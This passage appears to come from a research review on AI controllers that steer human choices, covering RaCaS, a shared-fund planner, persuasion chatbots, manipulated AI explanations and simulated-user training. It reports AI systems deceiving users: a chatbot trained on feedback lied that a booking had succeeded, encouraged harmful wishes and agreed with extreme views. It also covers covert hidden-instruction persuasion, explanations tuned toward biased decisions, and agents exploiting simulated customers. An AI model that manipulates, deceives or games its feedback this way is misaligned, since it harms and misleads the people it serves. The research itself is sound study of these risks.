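Two papers from 2025 seem to draw opposite lessons from the results. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, the organisers conclude that choice engineering was the most successful approach. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the best schedule, which was based on CATIE, significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their hand-designed program, RaCaS, got people to choose the target 69.8% of the time, more than any other entry.

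The two conclusions appear to rest on different tracks. RaCaS competed in the dynamic track and beat every entry in both tracks, so a CATIE schedule could have come first only among the static entries. The organisers' abstract and the university's statement don't name a track, but Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a 2023 preprint about the competition as covering the static track. The organisers' conclusion therefore seems to hold for schedules fixed in advance, and it is too broad for the whole competition.

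Even the static result is less clear than it seems. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the program's designers, describes a static schedule that the same team built from intuition. The schedule put the target's rewards early and delayed many of the other square's until the end. It also placed some of the other square's rewards where people had probably just won on the target, because the team assumed they would not switch straight after a win. It reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the static winner. Both accounts can be correct if the organisers compared CATIE with the intuitive schedules as a group, since one good schedule could match CATIE while the rest did worse.

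RaCaS beat the best static schedule by between 2 and 8 percentage points. But RaCaS could react to each choice and the static schedule could not, so this does not show that intuition is better than modelling. A fair test would compare RaCaS with a dynamic program built on a good model. Dezfouli and colleagues' controller comes close to that. It was tested on the same task under the same reward limit, also with people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and reached 70%. The two experiments ran separately, so they could have failed to reveal a small difference between the methods. Still, the trained controller has no visible advantage over RaCaS, which two doctoral students designed by hand.

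RaCaS gives people a pattern to discover. The students got the idea while testing static schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they thought they had worked out the logic. For the first 11 trials, every second click on the target earns a reward. The interval then grows to every third, fourth and fifth click, and shortens again in the last 40 trials. If the person tries the other square, the pattern stops until they have committed to the target again. The program places most of the other square's rewards on trials when the person is likely to be following the pattern, and the rest at the end.

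The winners of the two tracks both relied on the assumption that people look for patterns, which is built into CATIE but not Q-learning. The competition may therefore be less a test of equations against intuition than of which assumption about people is right. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues can't tell whether people liked being able to predict the rewards, felt more in control, or disliked uncertainty.

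People who played against RaCaS won about 25 of the 50 available rewards, no more than someone clicking at random would expect. Those who divided their clicks fairly evenly between the squares averaged 28 rewards, while the rest averaged 24.6. Each reward was worth one cent, so the loss was trivial, but these people were trying to win as much as they could, and the program led them away from rewards they could have had.

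RaCaS contains a few rules that express its designers' beliefs about people, but no trained predictor. An overseer who looked only for machine-learned models of behaviour would miss it.

### Training a planner to keep a shared fund going

The choice and response tasks set the controller against the person's interests. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, used the method to increase what people earned. Their controller, which they call a social planner, shares out a common fund among four players. The players decide how much to keep and how much to return, and whatever they return grows by 40%. If *R* is the fund, eᵢ the amount that player *i* receives and cᵢ the amount that player returns, the fund in the next round is

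min(200, R − Σeᵢ + 1.4·Σcᵢ).

The fund starts at its maximum of 200 and cannot recover once it is empty. If the planner hands out everything, the players have to return 1/1.4 of it, or about 71%, to keep the fund the same size. Each player can earn more in the short run by keeping more than the remaining 29%, but if everyone does so the fund shrinks. The planner aims to maximise the total that the four players keep over 40 rounds.

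There are two obvious ways to share out the fund, and both work badly. With equal shares, players who keep everything get as much in the next round as players who return everything. With shares in proportion to what each player last returned, a player who once returns nothing gets nothing from then on. Koster and colleagues also tried mixtures of the two, using the formula

eᵢ = w·R/4 + (1 − w)·R·cᵢ/Σcⱼ,

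where the *c* values come from the previous round. Setting *w* to 1 gives equal shares, 0 gives proportional shares, and 0.5 gives an even mixture.

To build the predictor, Koster and colleagues collected 537 games in which people played under various planners, including prototypes of the controller, and used them to train recurrent networks called virtual players. A virtual player takes in the current offers to all four players, what each returned in the last round and the size of the fund, and predicts how much one player will return. The controller then practised on groups of four virtual players for 500,000 training steps. Its design guaranteed equal offers in the opening round and ensured that how it treated a player did not depend on the order in which the players were listed.

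In the first experiment, 160 groups of four people played, each under one of four planners. Inequality is measured on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone earned the same and values near 1 mean one person earned almost everything.

| Planner | Inequality (Gini) | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Share of those with all four players still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | about 0.1 | 5% | all |
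| Even mixture | about 0.1 | 30% | all |
| Proportional shares | just under 0.4 | 60% | none |
| Trained planner | just over 0.2 | 65% | 55% |

Players earned about 150% more in total under the trained planner than under proportional shares, the best of the other three. Inequality was lower under equal shares and the even mixture, but mainly because the fund usually collapsed and everybody earned little. Proportional shares often kept the fund from collapsing by excluding most of the group.

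The trained planner also cut off players who had kept too much, but usually for only one to five rounds, after which it made a generous offer to bring them back in. It divided the money more equally when the fund was large and was stricter when the fund was low. Its offers predicted players' later returns better than players' past returns predicted its offers, so it was prompting contributions as well as rewarding them. The greedy controller in the investment game also used early generosity to raise later contributions, but kept the proceeds.

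The virtual players predicted the results with real groups very closely, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues' simulation of the choice task was too optimistic by about six points. This may be because 234 of the 537 games used to train the virtual players had prototype controllers, so some of the training data came from people whom a controller was already steering. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their predictors only on ordinary play.

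### Replacing the trained planner with a rule people could understand

A neural network that decides how much money people get is hard to explain to them. Koster and colleagues therefore studied what the planner did and wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule uses the mixture formula, but *w* now depends on how full the fund is:

w = (R/200)ᵏ.

The researchers tried many values of *k* on the virtual players and found that 22 gave the highest earnings. With an exponent this high, the rule shares equally only when the fund is nearly full. At 200 units it shares everything equally, at 190 units *w* is about 0.32, at 180 it is about 0.10, and at 150 it is almost zero. Sharing equally too early failed in simulation because returning players received too little to take a meaningful part in the game.

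A second experiment compared the rule, the trained planner and proportional shares, using 40 groups for each. Earnings were higher under the rule and the planner than under proportional shares, with no significant difference between the rule and the planner. Earnings were more equal under the rule than under the planner.

Koster and colleagues then trained new virtual players on 990 games, including games under the first planner and the simple rule, and used those players to train a new planner. Dezfouli and colleagues had proposed this kind of loop, in which experimenters retrain the predictor on data from the people they have just tried to steer, then retrain the controller. In a third experiment, with 80 groups for each planner, the new planner produced higher earnings than the simple rule, but the rule again led to a more equal result.

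People rated the rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation than the trained planner, and were more willing to play under it again. But the instructions explained how the rule would divide the money and described the planner only as aiming to make everyone as much money as possible, so the ratings may partly reflect the quality of the explanation. That disadvantage is partly inherent to the neural network, since its builders had no simple account of its behaviour to give. An experiment that withheld the explanation of the rule from half the groups could separate the effect of the explanation from that of the rule itself.

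A fourth experiment tested whether people responded well to the trained planner only while it was new to them. In it, 80 groups played three games in a row, either under the trained planner or under proportional shares. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round. The groups with proportional shares were also told that the fund would last if everyone kept 29%. Even so, earnings were higher under the trained planner in all three games. From the first game to the third, earnings rose under the planner and fell under proportional shares.

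A simple rule like this one can make some steering systems easier to oversee. A developer can use a neural network to discover what works, write a short rule that does nearly as well, and deploy only the rule. Players can then learn how it will treat them, and an inspector can check every decision by hand. In this game, using the rule would have reduced total earnings somewhat but increased equality. The rule worked here because most of the planner's success came from one relationship, between the size of the fund and the equality of the shares. A controller that relies on thousands of small adjustments to individual people might not be reducible to a short rule.

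### From short games to everyday systems

The same training method left people with more money in the shared-fund game and caused extra mistakes in the response task. These experiments do not settle whether a good objective makes the steering ethically acceptable.

The effects are unlikely to be as large in everyday life. RaCaS moved choices by 1.16 standard deviations, which is very large. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast this with a meta-analysis of nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented, whose average effect was 0.04 after correction for unpublished failures. The figures are not directly comparable, because a nudge often targets a single decision, while RaCaS made a hundred attempts with immediate feedback. RaCaS also controlled everything relevant that the person saw, and people had little reason to care about one cent. An app user can check other sources, ask a friend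 or close the app. Kuaishou's timing model, which works under these conditions, raised daily users by 0.1%.

Other features of the games made steering harder. The controllers in the choice and response tasks had four and two possible moves, the greedy partner had five, and none of them could write sentences. The reward limit also ruled out the most obvious tactic, which a shop with a budget for discounts could use freely.

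Koster and colleagues recruited participants from Britain and the United States but did not record their age or sex, so the results can't show whether the planner worked better for some groups than for others. Most sessions took 15 to 35 minutes. Even in the three-game experiment, the planner influenced each person for only about 80 rounds, far fewer than the recommendations a regular user of a video app might see in a month.

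## How a controller searches for the message predicted to work best

A controller can search for the message that a predictor scores highest at the moment of use, instead of training on simulated people. Kuaishou's controller does this when it picks the text of a notification. Researchers have also done it at every turn of a political argument, and have used a related method to rewrite the reasons an AI system gives for its advice.

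### Choosing the best of 12 replies

The political arguments come from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. About 42,000 UK adults took part in three experiments, some of them more than once. They chatted by text with language models instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final rating between people who had these chats and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

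The team trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to forecast how far a conversation would move the person's opinion. AI developers call a model that scores outputs in this way a reward model. The team cut each conversation into partial ones (the first turn, the first two turns and so on) so that the model learned to forecast the final result from any point. The team also trained it to predict the person's next reply, whether they would give the latest message a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation, but only to stop it from overfitting its training data.

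In the later experiments, this predictor chose what people read. After each message from a participant, another language model wrote *k* candidate replies, m₁ to mₖ, with *k* set at 12 in the second experiment and 20 in the third. The system then sent

m* = the mᵢ that maximises R(h, mᵢ),

where *h* is the conversation so far and R(h, m) is the effect on opinion that the predictor forecasts for the end of the conversation if the system sends *m*. This method is called best-of-*k* selection. The loop is closed, because each new set of candidates responds to what the person has just written.

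The search looks only one reply ahead, but it can still choose a reply that sets up a later argument, because R forecasts the outcome at the end of the conversation. In this respect R resembles the value V that Dezfouli and colleagues' controller learned in the two-squares game. However, R comes from conversations in which nothing selected the replies, so it estimates what will happen if the chatbot continues as usual rather than if it keeps sending the best of 12 replies.

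The team tested the method on two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Without selection, these models moved opinion by an average of 7.3 points, and selection added 2.32 points, or about a third. Selection made the small Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had taken an estimated 50 times as much computation to train. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with modest computing resources could therefore build highly persuasive systems. Their concern is fair, but the small Llama in this experiment relied on a much larger model, a version of GPT-4o, to select its messages.

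Commercial frontier models gained less from selection. It made no measurable difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third. The weighted average gain was 0.63 points, on top of 9.8 without selection. The researchers suggest that these models may write more consistent replies, which would leave the predictor less to choose between. The predictor's choice was also restricted with every model, because all the candidate replies in a conversation followed the same randomly assigned strategy, such as telling stories or citing evidence. A search across strategies would probably do better, so the researchers regard their estimate as a lower bound.

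Some simpler changes worked about as well as the search. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as it could. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4o made a larger difference, with the March 2025 version moving opinion 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version. Neither change required predicting belief change while the model was in use.

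The team also tried imitation, which uses the same kind of records without a predictor. They selected about 9,300 conversations in which people's opinions had moved further than their starting opinions and backgrounds would suggest, and trained the Llamas to write like the chatbots in those conversations. This added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. The gain may have been small because a large change of opinion may depend more on the person than on the chatbot's wording, and imitation copies the wording regardless. The reward model was trained on failures as well as successes, so it had a better chance of learning what distinguished them.

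### Personal details add little

Hackenburg and colleagues found that using personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive, despite the common fear that AI systems will find the argument that works on each individual. They tested three methods: telling the chatbot the person's initial rating and reasons, training chatbots on conversations that came with such details, and giving the details to the reward model so that it could choose replies for that person. The details included age, gender, education, ideology and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

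Earlier work had found no clear benefit from customising messages. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages with and without data about the reader, and detected no difference in their effect. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are consistent with a small effect that only a very large experiment could detect. They also fit the findings of Binz and colleagues and Shen and colleagues that predictors improved little or not at all when they received demographic details.

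Still, a chatbot can adapt to a person without prior data about them, because it can read what they write. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with a single 200-word message by the same model. The conversations were more persuasive by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. In a smaller study, Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction. Even if the larger study is right, the advantage may not come from tailoring, because a conversation of several turns also has room for many more arguments than a 200-word message.

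### More claims, and fewer of them accurate

The researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and had a version with web search rate each for accuracy. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Of the claims, 81% counted as accurate. Best-of-*k* selection lowered the share of accurate claims in the Llama models' conversations by 2.22 percentage points. Imitation training raised it by 4.89 points, although it did not make the models more persuasive. This may be because the team had left the weakest models' conversations out of the imitation data.

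A fall of 2.22 points is small, but other persuasive methods reduced accuracy more. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, given the chatbot, its training and its instructions. These moved opinion by 15.9 points and contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. Across all conversations, the averages were 9.4 points and 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate.

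Persuasion and inaccuracy seem to be linked by the number of claims. When the researchers compared instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Best-of-*k* selection added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.30 points each, those claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that selection gained, so the reward model's scores probably also depended on other qualities of the replies. This estimate is rough because the figure from comparing instructions may not apply to selected replies.

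Two findings suggest that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasion and not its cause. When the team told the large Llama to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts, but persuasion fell by 0.73 points, a change within the range of chance. Across all the conditions in the experiments, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive for a given total number of claims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that inaccuracy may increase because a model that keeps adding claims runs out of reliable facts and starts to use weaker material.

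The test with made-up information is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the instruction hardly changed the model's accuracy. The comparison across conditions is more convincing. If both results hold, a developer could make a persuasive model more truthful without making it less persuasive. But a controller that searches only for persuasion does not select for accuracy. R(h, m) does not include accuracy, so a false claim scores as well as a true one if people find them equally convincing.

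### Altering the reasons an AI system gives

When a message consists of numbers, a controller does not need a list of candidates. It can use gradient search, which starts from any values and repeatedly adjusts each number in the direction that improves the predicted result. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, NeurIPS 2024) applied this method to the explanations that accompany an AI system's advice. These explanations give each piece of information a positive or negative score. If the advice is that a defendant will reoffend, for example, a long criminal record might have a large positive score and the defendant's age a small negative one.

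People in the study made yes-or-no decisions with the help of an AI recommendation and its explanation. In the harmful version of the experiment, the controller tried to push them towards decisions that depended on the group a case belonged to.

| Decision | Accuracy of the AI's advice | Accuracy of the predictor | Harmful target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 76% | 74% | Yes for men, no for women |
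| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 62% | 79% | Yes for Black defendants, no for white ones |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | 65% | Yes if it leans Democratic, no if Republican |
| Is this text toxic? | 86% | 76% | Yes if its target is white, no if Black |

Li and Yin trained four small neural networks, one for each kind of decision, on the choices of 272 people who judged 15 cases each. Each network took as input the case *x*, the AI's recommendation, the explanation *e*, and the product of *x* and *e*, which represents how an explanation draws attention to parts of the case. It output the probability of each decision. The inputs contained nothing about the person, so the networks predicted what people in general would do.

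The controller then changed the explanation step by step, using the rule

e ← e − η · ∇[L(e) + λ · C(e)].

L(e) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigns to the target decision, so it falls as the target becomes more likely. C(e) is a penalty, equal to 1 if the scores in the explanation add up to the opposite of the AI's recommendation and 0 if they agree with it. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which the expression in brackets rises fastest. The size of each step is set by η, and the weight of the penalty by λ. The search started from random numbers and stopped when the predictor gave the target decision a probability of about 90%, or after 100 steps.

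This procedure never examines the AI model whose advice it is supposed to explain. It favours explanations that support the model's recommendation, but nothing else connects the explanation to how the model reached that recommendation.

Everyone who worked on the same kind of decision received the same AI recommendations, so only the explanations differed. Li and Yin compared the altered explanations with those from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP. They measured fairness by the gap in people's error rates between groups, for example how much more often people wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend. The altered explanations widened the gap in false positives for income and reoffending, and the gap in false negatives for biased text. They also seemed to widen the gap in false positives for toxic text, but the evidence was weaker.

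In the helpful version, the controller's target was a better decision instead. The researchers set this target with a statistical method that combines people's unaided judgement with the AI's advice and that generally did better than either alone. People who saw these explanations made more accurate decisions about income, reoffending and biased text. Accuracy did not improve for toxic text, where people with standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. As in the investment game, both versions used the same predictor and differed only in their target.

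People rarely seemed to notice anything wrong. After the task, they rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as transparency, usefulness and how easy they were to understand. The ratings for altered and standard explanations were mostly indistinguishable, whether the alterations were harmful or helpful. The clearest exception was the harmful version of the toxicity task, where people trusted the AI less than those who saw LIME explanations did. A simple automatic check might also have missed the harmful alterations, because the scores agreed with the AI's recommendation about as closely as LIME's did.

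Li and Yin inferred from the ratings that people noticed nothing odd, but did not ask them. Each person also saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with. Someone who uses the same system every day might spot a change more easily. Still, people rated explanations that began as random numbers about as transparent as real ones, which shows that such ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation is genuine.

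### Expert persuaders lose to AI without a separate predictor

The models in the political experiments of 2024 and 2025 are now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against people. These systems had no reward model and did no search. The researchers told each model to persuade by providing information, and the participant received whatever it wrote.

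The experiments used 10 UK policy issues and the same 0-to-100 scale. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders came from several groups, some of which could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Background | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | Online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
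| Selected members of the public | Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |

AI beat every group by 4.1 to 8.2 points. The coaching tool let debaters argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

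The AI's advantage appears to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. This supports the earlier finding about claims, although limiting length and speed also changes other things about a conversation.

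In the experiments, people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. This fits the by-product account, in which false claims are not especially persuasive. It also means that people do little to correct for an objective that does not penalise inaccuracy.

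AI was also better than people at persuading others to give away small amounts of money. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

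Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, when people received a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

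### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In all these conversations, researchers had paid people to discuss a set topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a general assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version for those eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their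 view.

The covert version shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21. These figures are shares of people in favour, so they aren't comparable with points on the 0-to-100 scale. On a broader three-question measure, the covert effect was just large enough to detect, at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

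This system also had no predictor of belief change. Velez and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the hidden instructions, scoring drafts on how often and how naturally the chatbot raised the subject, and on whether it did so equally for both sides. A second model deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced. The researchers had therefore tuned the system to deliver its message without arousing suspicion, rather than to find the words most likely to change someone's mind.

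Even getting the message into conversations was difficult. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert version had come across the subject of basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, typically in about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

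Low exposure is only part of the explanation. For people who encountered the covert argument, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They also used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. The top third had more than twice as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them as the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about something else may be much less persuasive than several minutes of debate.

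Some users noticed the covert persuasion. People with the covert version gave slightly higher ratings, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, when asked whether the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it, but their trust in it and their actual use did not measurably change. Li and Yin might have found a similar reaction if they had asked about bias and persuasion as directly.

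Suspicion can weaken persuasion, but most of the effect may remain. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT corrected economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. A short warning that the model was biased against the person's party reduced the correction's effect by 28%.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday subjects, so covert persuasion might do even worse on a more divisive issue. But they used only hidden instructions, and a company could also train its model to persuade. A reward model like the one in the *Science* study might find better wording for each passing remark. It would not make users talk about the economy more often, though, and a controller that raised the subject more often would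 be easier to notice.

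## How optimising against a predictor exploits errors and changes what is predicted

A controller that picks whatever its predictor scores highest can exploit both the predictor's errors about people and people's own mistakes, which the predictor has learned correctly. Simulated customers, for example, put up with mistakes that real customers object to, so an agent that practises on them can learn to be careless. Dezfouli and colleagues' response task is an example of the second kind, and it worked because people withhold responses less reliably as the task goes on.

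A trial on real people exposes errors in the predictor, because the controller does worse than it did in simulation. In the choice task, its score fell from 76.4% to 70%. Such a trial doesn't reveal when a controller is exploiting people's own mistakes, because the controller then does about as well as forecast. Correcting the predictor doesn't protect people from this exploitation and can make it more effective.

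### Why the top-scoring message disappoints

Suppose a language model writes 12 candidate messages, as in one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Each message has a true effect on opinion, and the predictor's score is that effect plus a random error. Assume that the effects and the errors are independent, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 points. The highest of 12 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score should be about

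1.63 × 1.41 ≈ 2.3 points above average.

Half of the variation in scores comes from the true effects and half from the errors. On average, only half of the winner's lead over the mean is real, or about 1.15 points. The predictor has no bias across the 12 messages as a group, but selection leads it to overestimate the winner, because a message is more likely to win if its error is positive.

Searching more candidates makes the overestimate larger. With 100 candidates, the winner is predicted to be 3.5 points better than average but is actually 1.8 points better. A worse predictor also makes the overestimate larger. If its errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner among 12 candidates is predicted to be 3.6 points better than average but is only 0.7 points better. An operator who estimates an effect's size from the predictor's scores will therefore be furthest off when the predictor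 is poor. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring people's opinions after the conversations.

By the same arithmetic, a better predictor can do more harm. If the effect is movement towards a false belief, a perfect predictor would choose a message from the 12 that moves people 1.63 points further than the average message does, instead of 1.15, which makes the advantage about 40% larger.

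### Leaving familiar ground

This example assumes that the errors are the same size for every message, which is reasonable if the candidates resemble the messages in the predictor's training data. But a controller that trains for hundreds of thousands of steps can drift towards outputs that are rare or absent in that data, where the predictor's estimates are mostly guesses. This is a form of distribution shift, in which a predictor's inputs come to differ from its training data. Here the controller causes the shift, and its search favours unfamiliar outputs that the predictor happens to overrate.

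In a conversation the problem can grow from turn to turn, because one badly predicted reply leads into an exchange that would not have happened with a real person. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derived a limit on the damage:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R · Σᵢ (H − i) · δᵢ, for i from 0 to H − 1.

J_real and J_sim are the total rewards that a controller can expect with real and simulated users, H is the number of turns, and R is the largest reward possible in one turn. The error δᵢ adds up the differences between the simulator's and a real person's probabilities of giving each possible reply at turn *i*. Early errors have more weight because they affect all the later turns. If δ is 0.1 throughout, the weighted sum is 5.5 for a ten-turn conversation and 21 for a twenty-turn one, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the limit. This limit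 is a worst case, and people often recover from misunderstandings in real conversations, which would keep the gap smaller.

Wang and colleagues also trained a small language model, Gemma-3-4B, to help simulated users edit documents and solve mathematics problems. After training with an ordinary language model prompted to play the user, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 82.3% to 89.3%, but its editing score, which measures how closely the final document matches a target, fell from 32.2 to 26.1. After training with a simulator fine-tuned on recorded conversations, it scored 91.5% in mathematics and 34.6 in editing. The researchers present this simulator as aligned with human behaviour, but a larger language model played the user in the recorded conversations. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of simulator affects the trained model's performance, but not that the better simulator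 resembles people.

### Agents that learn a simulated user's habits

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, tested whether a customer-service agent would learn the quirks of the model that played the customer in training. The agent was rewarded for leaving a database in the correct state, so pleasing the customer earned nothing by itself. But the agent needs information from the customer, and a predictable simulated customer may give away extra hints when the agent phrases a question a certain way.

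The researchers used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated customer and varied its temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. One agent trained with the customer at a temperature of 0.1, which makes replies nearly repeatable, and another trained with it at 1.0. The first agent earned higher rewards in training and earned them sooner.

When Zeng and colleagues replaced the customer with a different model, GPT-4.1, the first agent's score on retail tasks rose until about step 600 or 700 of training and then fell sharply, although its score with the original customer stayed high. The agent trained with the more random customer held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the first agent. Someone choosing between the two by training rewards alone would have deployed the worse one.

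Zeng and colleagues infer from these curves that the agent was exploiting its customer. The curves fit that explanation well, but they would also fit an agent that had merely become used to one style of reply. In either case, more training made the agent worse with other customers. Both customers were language models, so the size of the drop with real people is unknown.

There is reason to expect an agent's success rate to drop when real users replace simulated ones. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that an agent built on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users, but between 82.4% and 84.4% when three leading models played the user. Models that had not been trained as assistants erred in the other direction and lowered the agent's success rate by about 15 points.

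### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to train agents with more varied simulated users. Zeng and colleagues suggest using several models, giving them different personalities and having them interrupt at random. Phan and colleagues trained a simulator to show 13 awkward habits found in real conversations, such as keeping a requirement secret, gradually changing the request, or refusing to answer a clarifying question. They then froze the simulator and trained agents against it. Across eight kinds of task, these agents did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested on each of nine unfamiliar simulators. All nine were also language models, so they may share blind spots that people don't have.

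Varying the simulated user's behaviour also helps only if the agent can learn from the variation. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) deleted parts of the simulated user's replies before they reached the agent. Agents trained with incomplete replies, either alone or mixed with complete ones, served users who gave incomplete replies no better than agents trained only with complete replies. The deletions removed information the task depended on, and asking more questions recovered little of it.

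Another remedy is to make the predictor's scores pessimistic by subtracting a margin that grows with its uncertainty. Suppose message A has a predicted effect of 2 points with a typical error of 0.5, and message B has a predicted effect of 2.5 points with a typical error of 2. A controller that picks the highest predicted effect sends B. If it first subtracts one typical error from each, A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, so it sends A.

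Developers often estimate uncertainty by training several predictors and measuring how much their predictions differ. But predictors trained on the same records can make similar predictions that are all wrong. Pessimism also keeps the controller close to tactics that the records cover, so it may miss better ones. It also doesn't guard against tactics that reliably mislead people. A scam that has worked many times in the records has a high predicted effect and a small margin of error, so a pessimistic controller would choose it over an honest message that nobody has tried.

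Developers can also retrain the predictor on real responses to the controller, but they have to do so repeatedly. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), a simulated user was trained to sound natural by fooling a second model, which judged whether conversations were real. When the researchers trained the judge only once, the simulator exploited the judge's flaws, and its conversations became easier to tell from real ones. Retraining the judge throughout prevented this. A controller could similarly exploit a predictor of human behaviour that is not retrained.

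When a controller acts on people, each round of retraining exposes some of them to the errors its predictor still makes. Retraining also can't correct for harm that the records don't contain. If a customer regrets a purchase six months later and the objective counts only sales, the predictor will learn that the sales pitch works. Another problem is that later rounds use records from people the system has already steered.

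### Finding the users who are easily misled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a controller is trained on users who reward bad behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with ordinary safety training, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. After each batch of conversations, they adjusted the chatbot towards replies that users had rated highly and away from those they had rated badly. The study used about 128,000 opening situations of four types.

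| Situation | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem, such as drug use | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about an error | To lie that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | A good experience in the short term | To leave out the drawbacks |
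| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

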